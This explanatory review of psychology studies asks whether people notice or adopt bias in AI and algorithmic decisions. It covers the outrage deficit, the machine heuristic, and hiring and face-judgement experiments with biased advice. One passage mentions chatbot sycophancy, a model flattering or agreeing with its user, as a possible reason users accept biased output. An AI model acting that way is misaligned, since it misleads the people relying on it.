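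The kind of loss also mattered. Participants questioned the outcome most when it cost money, through insurance premiums, salaries or interest rates. They questioned it much less when an automated interview led to a job offer for only one of two equally good candidates, although they considered this the most likely of the nine scenarios to happen to them. This outcome may have seemed normal because people are used to losing out on jobs to equally good candidates.

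Kim and colleagues didn't include a human decision-maker, so their results don't show whether people would have judged a bank clerk more harshly. *For Me or Against Me?* made that comparison and found in four studies that people considered decisions that went against them fairer when they came from an AI. An unfavourable decision doesn't always make people suspicious of the machine, and neither does belonging to the disadvantaged group. Utz expected women to rate the algorithm that favoured men as less fair than men did, but the difference between the sexes appeared with the unbiased algorithm instead.

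Interviews help explain what different groups see in the same kind of text. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews about ChatGPT with nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men. The researchers had asked the chatbot for stories about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or simply "a person" doing ordinary things such as buying a car. In one story, a non-binary character called Jordan liked that a car could meet diverse needs because this was "a reflection of their fluid identity". In 40 stories about non-binary people, the chatbot mentioned misgendering 13 times.

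Non-binary and transgender participants found such portrayals condescending and stereotyped. Women noted that women were portrayed as emotional and traditional, and men noticed a lack of diversity but had fewer concerns. A reader who doesn't know any non-binary people might have found Jordan's story sympathetic. Non-binary participants also reported relatively high trust in ChatGPT's performance, so people can object to how a chatbot describes them and still depend on it for other work. The study had 25 interviews, so it is better evidence of what people object to than of how many people would object.

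### Other people's bias and one's own

People see bias more readily in other people's judgements than in their own, a tendency called the *bias blind spot*. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Çeliktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) used nine experiments with more than 6,000 people to test whether people see bias in an algorithm as readily as in other people's judgements, or only as readily as in their own.

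*Can the bias in algorithms help us see our own?* (Callahan, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants first rated how likely they were to rent various Airbnb listings. They saw each listing's star rating and the host's name, which was distinctively African American or distinctively white. The researchers then told them about a finding that a host's race can influence ratings like theirs. Finally, participants saw a set of ratings and judged, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely it was that bias had affected the ratings. One group saw their own ratings, labelled as their own. Two other groups also saw their own ratings, but one believed an algorithm had made them and the other believed another person had. A fourth group saw the ratings of a real algorithm that had learned from their choices.

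Participants saw more bias in the ratings when they thought an algorithm had produced them than when they recognised them as their own. The researchers found the same for gender, age and attractiveness, using profiles of drivers as well as hosts. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, by Morewedge, adds that the result held among women and Black participants. It also held when participants could earn a bonus for matching another person's judgement of the same ratings.

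Morewedge explains this by saying that people judge themselves and others on different evidence. Someone who has invited only men to speak at a conference can remember choosing them without thinking about gender, and may conclude that gender played no part. An audience member sees only that all the speakers are men. An algorithm's reasoning is as hidden from users as another person's, so they have to judge it by its results. Consistent with this, the participants with the largest blind spots showed the largest gap between how much bias they saw in themselves and in the algorithm.

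Self-protection probably contributed. Participants thought race had influenced the algorithm more than it had influenced them, but they saw no such difference for star ratings, which people have little reason to be ashamed of using.

The comparison between the algorithm and other people matters most for the question of trust. Users saw about as much bias in the algorithm's ratings as in another participant's. If they believed that machines were more impartial than people, they should have seen less in the algorithm's. Two opposite beliefs about algorithms could have cancelled out, as in other label experiments, but a strong and general faith in machines' fairness would be hard to reconcile with this result.

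The experiments apply only partly to everyday use. The researchers told participants which bias to look for, so the experiments tested how people judge bias, not whether they notice it unprompted. The ratings were also identical under the different labels, so a higher score for the algorithm shows only that people were more willing to call the ratings biased when they were labeled as an algorithm's.

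That readiness helped in the last experiment, in which participants could correct the ratings. They were more likely to do so when they thought the ratings came from an algorithm, and their corrections reduced the bias. But many users adopt a machine's work as their own. A teacher who edits a chatbot's school reports until they sound like her may come to judge them as she judges her own writing, by what she meant rather than by the pattern across the class. A chatbot's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter its user, could make this more likely.

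### Do people who think well of AI miss more?

In the German hiring experiment, among people who used the biased algorithm, those who reported the bias rated algorithms in general as less objective than those who didn't (3.74 versus 4.89 on a seven-point scale). Trust may have hidden the bias from some people, but they all gave these ratings after the task, so noticing the bias may instead have lowered people's opinion of algorithms.

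The group that used the fair algorithm offers a partial check, because people were assigned to it at random. Its average rating was 4.67. If distrust had led people to notice the bias, and noticing had changed nobody's opinion, the group that used the biased algorithm should have had about the same average. If trust had played no part in who noticed, and noticing had lowered the average rating among the 42% who noticed from 4.67 to 3.74, the whole group's average should have been about 4.28. The actual average was 4.41, between the two predictions, and the groups were too small to rule out either.

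Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, studied attitudes to AI in a task with clear right answers. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them real and half AI-made, and asked which were which. Each face came with guidance, which was wrong half the time. Some participants believed the guidance came from an AI, and others believed it came from people.

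People agreed with the AI's guidance on an average of 48.4 of the 80 faces and with the human guidance on 46.9, a gap that could be due to chance. Attitudes towards AI mattered more than the source of the guidance. Among people with AI guidance, each one-point step towards a less negative view of AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 0.19 drop in sensitivity (d′). For a typical participant, that would mean getting about 63% of the faces right instead of 67%.

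As in the work of Berger and colleagues, the paper counts following correct guidance as a hit and following wrong guidance as a false alarm. So d′ measures how well people told good guidance from bad, and c measures how readily they followed it. (The paper interprets c as a preference for answering "real", which doesn't fit this definition.) Attitudes to AI predicted d′ but not c. People with fewer doubts about AI didn't follow the guidance more often overall, but they were worse at choosing when to follow it. We would expect this if trust made people check the guidance less carefully without making them more likely to follow it.

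The result needs some caution. Pearson and colleagues summarise it as an effect of "more positive attitudes", but it appeared only on the part of the questionnaire that measures negative views, with statements such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". Enthusiasm for AI's benefits predicted nothing. Here too, participants answered the questionnaire after the task. The link was significant with AI guidance and not with human guidance, but that doesn't establish that the link differed between the two groups. Finally, users can catch a wrong label on a face by looking at a single case, which isn't true of most embedded social bias.

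A survey of students suggests that they don't trust machine answers unconditionally, although its main statistic is misleading. For *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, Talukdar and Salmani (2026) first had ChatGPT write 360 stories about a day in the life of people in nine occupations. Nurses were female in 90% of their stories, and construction workers were male in 95% of theirs. The model was GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, so these percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The researchers then surveyed 100 students at a Canadian university, 71 of them men.

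The study's central finding is an "awareness–trust gap" of 57.2 percentage points, which is the difference between two averages. On average, 76.7% of students agreed with each of three statements about bias, such as that AI can be biased (89%), and 19.5% agreed with each of four statements about trust, such as being comfortable with AI in hiring (16.3%).

The gap doesn't measure anything in particular, because it comes from subtracting answers to different questions and depends on which statements the researchers chose. Leaving out the awareness statement about the underrepresentation of minorities in training data would raise the gap to 68 points. One of the four trust statements was about whether the people behind AI would follow diversity guidelines, not about AI itself. The researchers also kept fifteen students who failed an attention check. Without them, the gap was 63.9 points.

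People who know that AI can be biased have a good reason not to trust it with hiring, though Talukdar and Salmani call this combination of high awareness and low trust a paradox. A gap of zero between awareness and trust could mean that everyone knew about the bias and trusted AI anyway.

The separate answers are more useful. Only 19% of the students trusted AI to make ethical decisions, and 10.2% found it acceptable for AI to grade video interviews. Asked if they had ever experienced bias from an AI, 41% said yes and 37% were unsure, but the survey didn't test how well they could find bias in an actual answer. Most of them used AI anyway, 79% of them for schoolwork, and the trust questions were about more serious decisions than that. A student who would refuse an AI interviewer may still accept a chatbot's story about a nurse without checking it for bias.

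## Why do machine answers seem objective, and does that hide bias?

Many people expect a machine to be fairer than a person because it has no feelings about the people it judges. This helps explain why people are often less angry when an algorithm discriminates than when a person discriminates in the same way. There is much less evidence that expecting fairness stops people from noticing bias, and in some experiments they judged the algorithm more harshly.

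### A shortcut about machines

Sundar, one of the researchers behind the emotion-reader experiments, proposed the machine heuristic in 2008 as part of a theory of how people decide what to believe online. Readers rarely have time to check what they find, so they rely on cues such as who or what seems to have produced it. If a website says that a computer picked its news stories, a reader may recall a general belief about machines, such as that they have no political opinions, and conclude that the selection is unbiased without opening any of the stories.

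The shortcut needs both a belief and a cue that brings it to mind, so a machine label should sway only people who think machines are impartial. *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) tested this with 233 people, who each read a short factual claim, either accurate or inaccurate, tweeted from the profile of a human journalist or an AI news bot. Participants who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic rated the source as more credible and objective, and the tweet as more accurate and less biased. The type of profile made no significant difference overall. In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, it mattered only among strong believers.

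People who believed machines are accurate tended to give better ratings, which is odd because the machine label hardly affected ratings. Jung and colleagues think people still recognise the label but no longer treat the source differently because of it. People who call machines accurate may instead be more trusting of any source. In either case, a high score on a machine-heuristic questionnaire doesn't show that the machine label made an answer look unbiased.

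The belief that matters most for social bias is that machines discriminate less than humans. *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2022) reports seven studies in which people assumed this because they thought algorithms were more accurate and less emotional. People were also more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them when they feared discrimination.

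Surveys suggest that this belief is common but far from universal. *For Me or Against Me?* cites a 2022 survey by the American pollster Pew Research Center. Among people who saw racial discrimination as a problem in hiring and performance reviews, 54% thought AI would make things fairer and 13% thought it would make the problem worse. But *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) cites an earlier Pew survey in which 45% of Black respondents and 25% of White respondents considered financial algorithms unfair, and 61% and 49% said the same of criminal justice algorithms. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because someone can think an algorithm is unfair and still prefer it to a prejudiced manager.

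### No prejudice and no exceptions

Bias might seem less serious, or less like bias, when it comes from an algorithm. One of the main explanations psychologists have proposed is that an algorithm has no motive to be prejudiced. When a manager rejects women, people suspect that the manager dislikes them or thinks little of them, and that suspicion is much of what makes the rejection offensive. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* that people see less prejudice behind an algorithm's decisions and are therefore less outraged by them. They call this difference the *algorithmic outrage deficit*.

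Machine answers also seem objective because algorithms seem to apply the same rules to everyone. In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (2021), Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that people were less likely to see bias in a decision that produced racial or gender disparities when an algorithm made it than when a person did. Members of stigmatised groups showed the same tendency.

The two explanations predict different failures. A user who thinks only that an algorithm has no motive can still recognise a disparity as bias, but may mind it less. A user who thinks that the algorithm treats everyone alike may not call the disparity bias at all, and may instead conclude that so few women got through because they were less qualified. This may be why Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that believing in equal treatment led people to endorse stereotypes and made them less willing to act against possible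 discrimination.

An algorithm can apply one rule to everybody, as many do, and still be unfair. The hospital risk score used the same formula for every patient and was biased.

People's feelings about being judged may also matter. University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024) describes research on companies that vary prices by customer characteristics such as age and gender. Customers often felt exploited, but they were more tolerant if they knew an algorithm had set the price, partly because they felt less judged. USC Marshall's 2024 summary of the same research adds that this greater tolerance didn't appear in every pricing situation.

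### How large is the outrage deficit?

Bigman and colleagues based their experiments on a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then scrapped. The tool had marked down applicants whose résumés contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain". In the experiments, an outside audit finds that an invented company, AeonTech, hires almost no women because of how it screens applications. Half the participants read that a self-learning algorithm had systematically given women fewer stars than men, and the other half read that a human-resources (HR) specialist had.

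The table gives average ratings from 0 to 100. The first three rows come from an experiment with 230 people and the last from one with 770.

| Rating | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminated against women | 80 | 89 |
| Was objective | 51 | 25 |
| Had a prejudiced motive | 54 | 72 |
| Participant's outrage | 61 | 73 |

The largest difference between the algorithm and the specialist was in objectivity, but the algorithm's rating of 51 was only the middle of the scale. Participants doubted the specialist's objectivity more strongly than they believed in the algorithm's. The researchers measured objectivity by asking whether the screener was data-driven, relied on facts and was unaffected by personal opinions. An algorithm that had learned from decades of sexist hiring could fit all three descriptions reasonably well, so someone could rate it as highly objective without thinking it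 was fair.

The 12-point difference in outrage equals 0.42 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who read about the specialist would be angrier about 62% of the time. After the first 240 participants, the difference was not statistically significant (p = .098), so the researchers registered a plan to enlarge the sample to about 800. Testing twice raises the risk of a false positive, but the final difference was too large for this to be a serious worry (p < .001).

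Five further experiments on race, age and gender discrimination also found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, with effects from d = 0.26 to d = 0.80. The largest effect came from the smallest sample, 122 people. The d = 0.26 result is probably the best guide to how the general public would react, because it came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the UK population. An effect of this size means that a randomly chosen participant who read about discrimination by a person would be angrier than one who read about discrimination by an algorithm about 57% of the time. In the UK sample, men were clearly less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination against women than by a person's, but the difference among women was smaller and could have been due to chance (p = .052).

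The most important limit is that participants read that discrimination had occurred. In the AeonTech story, the audit had noticed the disparity, traced its cause and called it discrimination before participants rated anything. Their average rating of 80 for discrimination suggests that most of them accepted the audit's finding. The experiments therefore measure how people judge discrimination, and mostly how bad they think it is once they know about it. They don't measure whether people would notice it, although Bigman and colleagues warn in their conclusion that the deficit could make it easier for discrimination "to go unnoticed and unopposed".

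It isn't necessarily a mistake to be less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. Bigman and colleagues don't claim that this is irrational, and someone can reasonably be less angry at a faulty tool than at a bigot while wanting both out of the hiring process.

### Is the missing motive the reason?

In the experiment with 770 people, participants' ratings of prejudice accounted for the whole difference in outrage: among people who saw equal prejudice in the screener, the algorithm and the specialist provoked about the same outrage. This supports the theory less strongly than it seems to, because the prejudice questions came just before the outrage questions and overlapped with them. Someone who has just agreed strongly that a screener "is sexist" is unlikely to then say that its actions don't anger them.

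A stronger test is to change the apparent motive and see whether outrage follows. In another experiment, 783 people read about biased hiring at Amazon by a specialist or by one of three versions of an algorithm. The first version came with no information about its makers. The second came from a company run by men that underpaid women and had a reputation for being hostile to them, and the third from a women-run company with equal pay. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was:

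- 5.85 for the human specialist
- 5.83 for the algorithm from the sexist company
- 5.52 for the algorithm with no information about its makers
- 4.96 for the algorithm from the egalitarian company

The outrage deficit disappeared when the programmers seemed sexist. People can therefore see prejudice in a machine if they can trace it to the humans who built it. However, some participants may have been angry at the sexist company for underpaying women, regardless of what its algorithm did. As in the earlier experiment, the difference between the human and the ordinary algorithm became significant only after the researchers doubled the sample (p = .115 for the first 480 people).

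Another experiment was harder for the motive theory to explain. Bigman and colleagues described the same kind of algorithm to 737 people either as a calculating tool or as something humanlike that formed tastes and opinions. The humanlike description raised the rating for prejudiced motive from 46 to 60, but outrage stayed at 52. The researchers suggest that the description also made people more forgiving, which cancelled out the effect of the perceived prejudice. This is plausible, but they proposed it after their prediction had failed. Perceived prejudice may contribute to outrage but not be enough to produce it.

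A lack of technical knowledge doesn't seem to explain why people are less outraged at algorithms. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, average outrage was 6.16 out of 7 for an algorithm and 6.60 for a person. The gap was larger among people who said they knew more about AI. They may have been more likely to see skewed data as the cause, but the researchers didn't test this.

The Norwegian study also measured support for action, where the deficit largely disappeared. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they wanted the screener fired or replaced, or in whether they thought the company should apologise, run an internal audit and try to hire more women. A sample this small could have missed a modest difference. Even so, the result shows why anger is a poor substitute for measuring action directly, since people can be calmer about a biased algorithm and just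 as determined to get rid of it.

### Does the organisation escape blame?

Outrage at a discriminatory act is different from outrage at the company responsible for it. Bigman and colleagues asked 458 people how outraged they were at AeonTech before and after they learned that its screening discriminated against women. Before they learned this, outrage was already higher among people told that the company used an algorithm than among those told it used a human specialist (24 against 11 on a scale from 0 to 100). Afterwards, it rose to 65 in the algorithm group and 60 in the human group, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was smaller in the algorithm group, as the theory predicts, but that group's outrage at the company still ended up at least as high.

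When participants compared two companies side by side, they did judge the one with the algorithm less harshly, rating it 54 on a scale of blame, anger and desire to punish, against 60 for the one with the human specialist. When the screening favoured women instead and the companies were among the best in their industry for gender equality, participants also praised the company with the algorithm less (42 against 51). This supports the motive theory, since an algorithm has no desire to help or harm women.

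The difference was larger for legal liability. The researchers asked 225 men whether AeonTech was liable for intentional discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law against discrimination at work. The average rating was 49 when an algorithm had done the screening and 67 when a person had. But the researchers told participants that such a claim requires proof of intentional prejudice, so some may have just applied that rule. US law also lets applicants sue over hiring practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. A question about that kind of claim might have produced a smaller difference.

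Blaming an algorithm for discrimination does not seem to help public bodies avoid responsibility. In a survey of 2,483 people in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*) found that people held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by staff. Respondents held an organisation more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had. Citizens may expect a government office to answer for any tool it uses, especially one it made.

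### Experiments in which the machine came off worse

Bigman also co-authored research that found the opposite of his earlier result. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a poster presented at a psychology conference, reported four studies with 1,252 people. Participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who took the same discriminatory action. A conference poster deserves less weight than a full paper with eight studies, but this one directly contradicts the first step of the motive theory. At the least, people don't always consider algorithms free of prejudice.

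Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, came closer to testing whether people notice bias, because they didn't tell participants about any. Their 179 participants saw ten loan applicants one at a time, each with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay. Half believed a credit analyst had made the predictions, and half believed a statistical model had. For each applicant, participants guessed whether the prediction was right, learned whether the applicant had repaid, and rated how fair the prediction was.

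Each version had four wrong predictions, all about people who had in fact repaid. In the unbiased version, two of these people were men and two were women. In the biased version, all four were women.

Participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst (d = −0.33), even though the two made identical predictions. Before the first mistake, participants had rated them about equally. After that mistake, fairness ratings fell further for the model than for the analyst in the biased version, but the drops did not differ significantly in the unbiased version.

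Mok and colleagues conclude that people punish an algorithm more for a biased mistake than for an unbiased one. But at the first mistake, participants had seen only one creditworthy woman turned down, so they couldn't have seen a pattern. They may have reacted as they did because they had already heard of algorithms being unfair to women. If so, their reaction reflected what they knew about society more than any bias they detected in the ten cases.

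The final comments are better evidence of what participants noticed, because the question asked only for their thoughts. One participant wrote that the model never predicted that a woman would repay, "regardless of their situation". Of the comments the researchers could classify, 8 of 34 about the model mentioned unfairness, compared with 4 of 44 about the analyst. These numbers are too small to rule out chance. Two people who had seen the analyst wrongly reject all four creditworthy women even called the analyst fair. If anything, participants seem to have noticed the bias less when the predictions were attributed to a human than when they were attributed to a machine.

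Sarial-Abi and Giannetti studied people in groups harmed by discrimination. They argue that these people react worse when an algorithm seems to sort people by social group as humans do. Their experiments varied the explanation for the bias. In one, 380 African Americans read about a car insurer whose algorithm was biased either against Black drivers or in their favour. Among those told it was biased against Black drivers, the average opinion of the insurer was 1.81 out of 7 when they read that the algorithm had used a proxy for race, such as a postcode, and 2.34 when they read no such explanation. In another, 366 African Americans read about a hospital whose face-recognition system was biased for or against Black doctors. Those told it was biased against Black doctors were less willing to recommend the hospital if the cause was unrepresentative training data (3.24 against 4.04).

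A statistical explanation had the opposite effect. In a third experiment, 422 women read about a university whose algorithm had either disadvantaged or favoured female students in its course offers. Among those who read that it had disadvantaged them, women who were told the algorithm used a statistical rule rated the university higher (4.66) than women given no such explanation (4.11). Sarial-Abi and Giannetti define a statistical rule as one that uses factual, historical information about a group, such as that women take more leave. Such a rule uses group membership more openly than a postcode does, yet women reacted to it less negatively, perhaps because it sounded objective. This is some of the best evidence that appearing objective can soften people's judgement of bias, even among those the bias harms.

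The researchers also analysed 2,244 complaints that older Americans had sent to a financial regulator about algorithms. Complaints that mentioned discrimination were more negative in tone and more likely to contain words associated with stereotypes of older people. This evidence is weak because the search for discrimination counted any word containing "fair", which would include complaints that merely cited the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The stereotype words also included ordinary ones such as "vacation" and "grandchild".

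None of these experiments included a human decision-maker. They show which kinds of algorithmic bias people mind most, but not whether people would have minded the same treatment more if it had come from a person.

### What people compare the machine with

People's opinion of a machine also depends on how they see the alternative. University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries. Participants rated how likely they thought they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring by AI and by human recruiters, with half rating AI first and half rating humans first. People who had just thought about human recruiters saw AI more favorably, and considering AI first made people more critical of humans.

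Changing the order of two questions shifted participants' opinions, even though neither order gave them any information about how fair a particular system was. A company could therefore make a biased hiring tool look acceptable by talking about the prejudices of human recruiters, without improving the tool.

Whether a decision comes from an AI or a human seems to matter most to people who lose out. *For Me or Against Me?* found that people considered unfavourable decisions fairer when they came from an AI than from a human, and reacted to them less negatively. The paper's explanation is that people who get what they want don't look closely at who decided, while people who lose ask whether the decision-maker was biased against them, and an AI gives them less reason for suspicion because it seems unemotional. Reminding participants that AI can be biased reduced this advantage. However, losing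 a workplace dispute isn't the same as discrimination, and for most of these decisions participants were given no information about how other groups fared.

Telling people about historical injustice has had mixed effects on their views of algorithms. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025), a hiring experiment with 716 people, some participants learned about past discrimination by employers. Those from historically advantaged groups became more negative about discriminatory algorithms, but those from disadvantaged groups became more positive. The second result may be another effect of comparison, since even a flawed algorithm can look good compared with a long record of human prejudice. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found that similar information had no significant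 effect on views of any type of algorithm. The two findings may be compatible, because opposite reactions in two groups can cancel out in an average.

The hiring experiment also told some participants that algorithms learn from past human decisions, which had no effect on their views. Yet *For Me or Against Me?* describes earlier research in which people who expected discrimination preferred to be evaluated by an algorithm, but not when they were told this same fact. The results may differ because participants had different decisions to make. Knowing where an algorithm's training data came from helps someone choose whether to trust it, but adds little if they have already read that it discriminates.

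### What could reconcile the results?

The studies that compare algorithms with people differ in several ways at once, which makes their results look more contradictory than they may be.

| Study | How participants learned of the bias | What they judged | Verdict on the algorithm, compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and colleagues | A story stated it | Outrage at the act | Milder |
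| Bonezzi and Ostinelli | Decisions had unequal results | Whether the decisions were biased | Milder |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | A survey described it | The organisation's responsibility | No milder |
| Surdel and colleagues | They considered a discriminatory action | Sexist motive | Harsher |
| Mok and colleagues | They saw individual mistakes | Fairness | Harsher |

Whether a machine seems objective probably depends partly on whether people see it make mistakes. Someone reading an audit's conclusion mainly has to decide whom to blame and how much, so motive matters a great deal. But people who watch a model repeatedly reject reliable borrowers can see that it performs badly, and they may then stop seeing it as fair.

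How biased an algorithm seems also depends on which human it is compared with. An HR specialist who has systematically marked women down is obviously sexist, and almost any algorithm would look fair by comparison. A credit analyst who misjudges four borrowers might only be careless. This could also help explain why people in the bias blind spot experiments saw about as much bias in an algorithm's ratings as in another participant's, since those ratings came with no story that made the human look especially guilty.

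People's beliefs about what caused the bias probably matter as well. Bigman and colleagues asked 183 people how a biased screening algorithm had come about. Participants agreed about equally that it mimicked past decisions, reflected its programmers' views and made its own independent decisions. If people have no settled explanation, small details in a story could sway them towards one. For example, an algorithm would seem prejudiced if sexist programmers built it but neutral if it followed a statistical rule. News coverage of biased AI may have had the same effect on a larger scale, which could help explain why Surdel and colleagues found people readier to see algorithms as sexist, although they didn't test this.

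These conditions leave out the situation in which a belief in machines' objectivity should matter most, when people have neither an audit nor obvious mistakes to alert them to bias. The doctors who used the hospital risk score were in that situation. To find out whether trust hides this kind of bias, researchers would have to give people a biased but accurate system, label it as human for some and as a machine for others, and see who raised the problem unprompted. The experiments on outrage don't test this because they begin after someone has raised the problem.

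## Do users take on the bias of the systems they rely on?

Users often take on a system's bias, at least in part. In experiments where researchers planted a known bias in a system's advice without telling participants, people's decisions moved towards the bias, and some of the shift remained after the advice stopped. People even followed advice that ran against common stereotypes, so prejudices they already shared with the system can't fully explain the effect. But following a biased system doesn't prove that a user missed its bias. Some participants knew the advice was faulty and may have followed it anyway, and others saw too little of it to find a pattern.

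### Choosing between equal candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States screened résumés for 16 occupations across 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were men matched for quality, two of them White and two of another race (Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant). The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose that person. In the remaining scenarios, participants therefore chose two men of one race and one of the other.

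Everyone began with a scenario without advice and then did three with simulated AI recommendations, in random order:

- *Neutral* advice recommended one White candidate and one of the other race.
- *Moderate* advice imitated real systems. The researchers had three language models rank résumés, and then favoured White candidates as often as the models had.
- *Severe* advice recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

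For some participants, the researchers reversed the direction of the moderate and severe bias. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured White candidates for high-status jobs, such as construction manager. The participants' figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Advice | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
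| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate, against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the moderate advice almost exactly. They resisted the severe advice slightly but still followed it about nine times in ten, whichever race it favoured. Results were similar for low-status jobs, such as housekeeper. For these jobs, participants favoured White candidates in 41% of scenarios without advice, 85% when severe advice favoured White candidates and 14% when it favoured non-White candidates.

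Even a participant who followed severely biased advice completely had to invite one man it had passed over, so the 90% doesn't mean that White men got nine interviews in ten. Without advice, each qualified candidate had about a 75% chance of an interview. When severely biased advice favoured White candidates for high-status jobs, their chance rose to about 95% and the other candidates' chance fell to about 55%.

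Overall, participants did not resist the system's advice when it favoured Black candidates for high-status jobs, which suggests that they weren't following it because they agreed with it. Their own beliefs about race and status were also weak predictors of their choices. The researchers measured these beliefs with direct questions and with an implicit association test, which times how fast people sort words and pictures to see which race they link more readily with high status.

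Taking the test may have mattered more than the score. Participants who took it before screening résumés favoured Black candidates for high-status jobs 13% more, and Hispanic candidates 12.7% more, than those who took it afterwards. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the test made people more resilient to biased AI, but the evidence is thin because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The order of the tasks also changed choices across the scenarios as a whole, including those without AI advice, so people may have become more careful about stereotypes in general without getting better at resisting biased AI.

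### Advice that fits a stereotype

The participants in the résumé experiment had no clear racial preference until they picked one up from the AI. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on people who did start with a bias. Across them, 782 people judged strangers' characters from photographs.

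Participants picked two or three traits from a short list for each of 24 faces. Earlier raters had scored every trait from strongly female-stereotyped to strongly male-stereotyped, so the researchers could measure bias as the gap in scores between the traits a participant picked for men and for women. Participants then judged 24 new faces with advice that they believed came from an AI and were free to ignore.

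On average, every group began with a bias in the stereotyped direction. Advice that always suggested male-typed traits for men and female-typed traits for women increased this bias. Advice that did the opposite reversed it, and participants chose more male-typed traits for women than for men. In the first two experiments, the advice was only two highlighted words, without explanation.

Allan and colleagues measured how much of the AI's bias passed to people by dividing the participants' gap by the gap in the advice. In the second experiment, this ratio was 0.46 for stereotyped advice and 0.29 for counter-stereotyped advice. They conclude that stereotyped advice spreads more effectively.

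That measure overstates the difference because it ignores where people started. Suppose participants start with a stereotyped gap of 0.17 points, and the advice has a gap of 2 points in either direction. They would end at 0.92 with stereotyped advice and at 0.58 in the opposite direction with counter-stereotyped advice. Dividing these results by 2 gives the reported shares of 0.46 and 0.29, but both groups would have moved 0.75 points.

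How often participants accepted the advice is better evidence of resistance. They accepted male-typed suggestions for women about as readily as female-typed ones, but they were less willing to accept female-typed suggestions for men. Allan and colleagues think this may be because campaigns for gender equality have challenged stereotypes of women for decades and largely left stereotypes of men alone. (Like other agreement rates, theirs includes traits that participants would have chosen anyway.)

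Explanations helped counter-stereotyped advice more than stereotyped advice. In the last two experiments, the AI model GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of each person, using traits the researchers supplied. Participants took on 0.45 of the counter-stereotyped bias in one experiment and 0.40 in the other, compared with 0.51 of the stereotyped bias in both. Neither difference was statistically significant. Highlighted words may have been enough to persuade people who already half-believed the message, while people may have needed some argument to accept an unfamiliar one.

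Neutral descriptions had less reliable effects. They removed participants' bias when the model stayed close to the neutral words it was given, but not when it could paraphrase them freely. In the second case, participants picked the neutral traits less often. A system can therefore give even-handed advice and still leave its users' bias unchanged.

### Bias that outlasts the advice

Two older sets of experiments suggest that people learn from a system as well as copy it, so its influence may continue after they stop using it.

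Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a small bias from people to an AI and back to people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether each group looked more sad or more happy. They answered "sad" 53% of the time, although this was correct for exactly half the groups. An image-recognition model trained on these answers then called 65% of new groups sad.

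The model exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When there are few clues to the right answer in the examples, a model can improve its score by choosing the more common one. To check this, the researchers trained the model on random answers with a slight tilt towards "sad", and it labelled every group sad.

A further 50 people judged 300 groups of faces. After each answer, they saw the biased model's answer and could change their own. They switched in about 33% of the cases where the model disagreed with them. The share of groups they called sad before seeing the model's answer also rose, from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

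Other participants saw answers from people, and some saw answers with the wrong label. The last column of the table shows how much more often participants' own first answers were "sad" after they had seen others' answers than before.

| Who gave the answers | Who participants thought gave them | Switched after a disagreement | Rise in participants' "sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
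| AI | A person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 11% | 0.9 points (could be chance) |

Switching depended mainly on whether the answers were labelled as coming from an AI or from people. Answers from people were almost three times as persuasive when participants thought an AI had given them. This is strong evidence that beliefs about machines increase reliance, because the answers came from people in both cases. The belief was reasonable here, since a computer might well be better at averaging 12 faces in half a second. The drift in participants' own answers also depended on whether the answers they saw really came from an AI or from people, probably because the AI's bias was larger and more consistent than people's.

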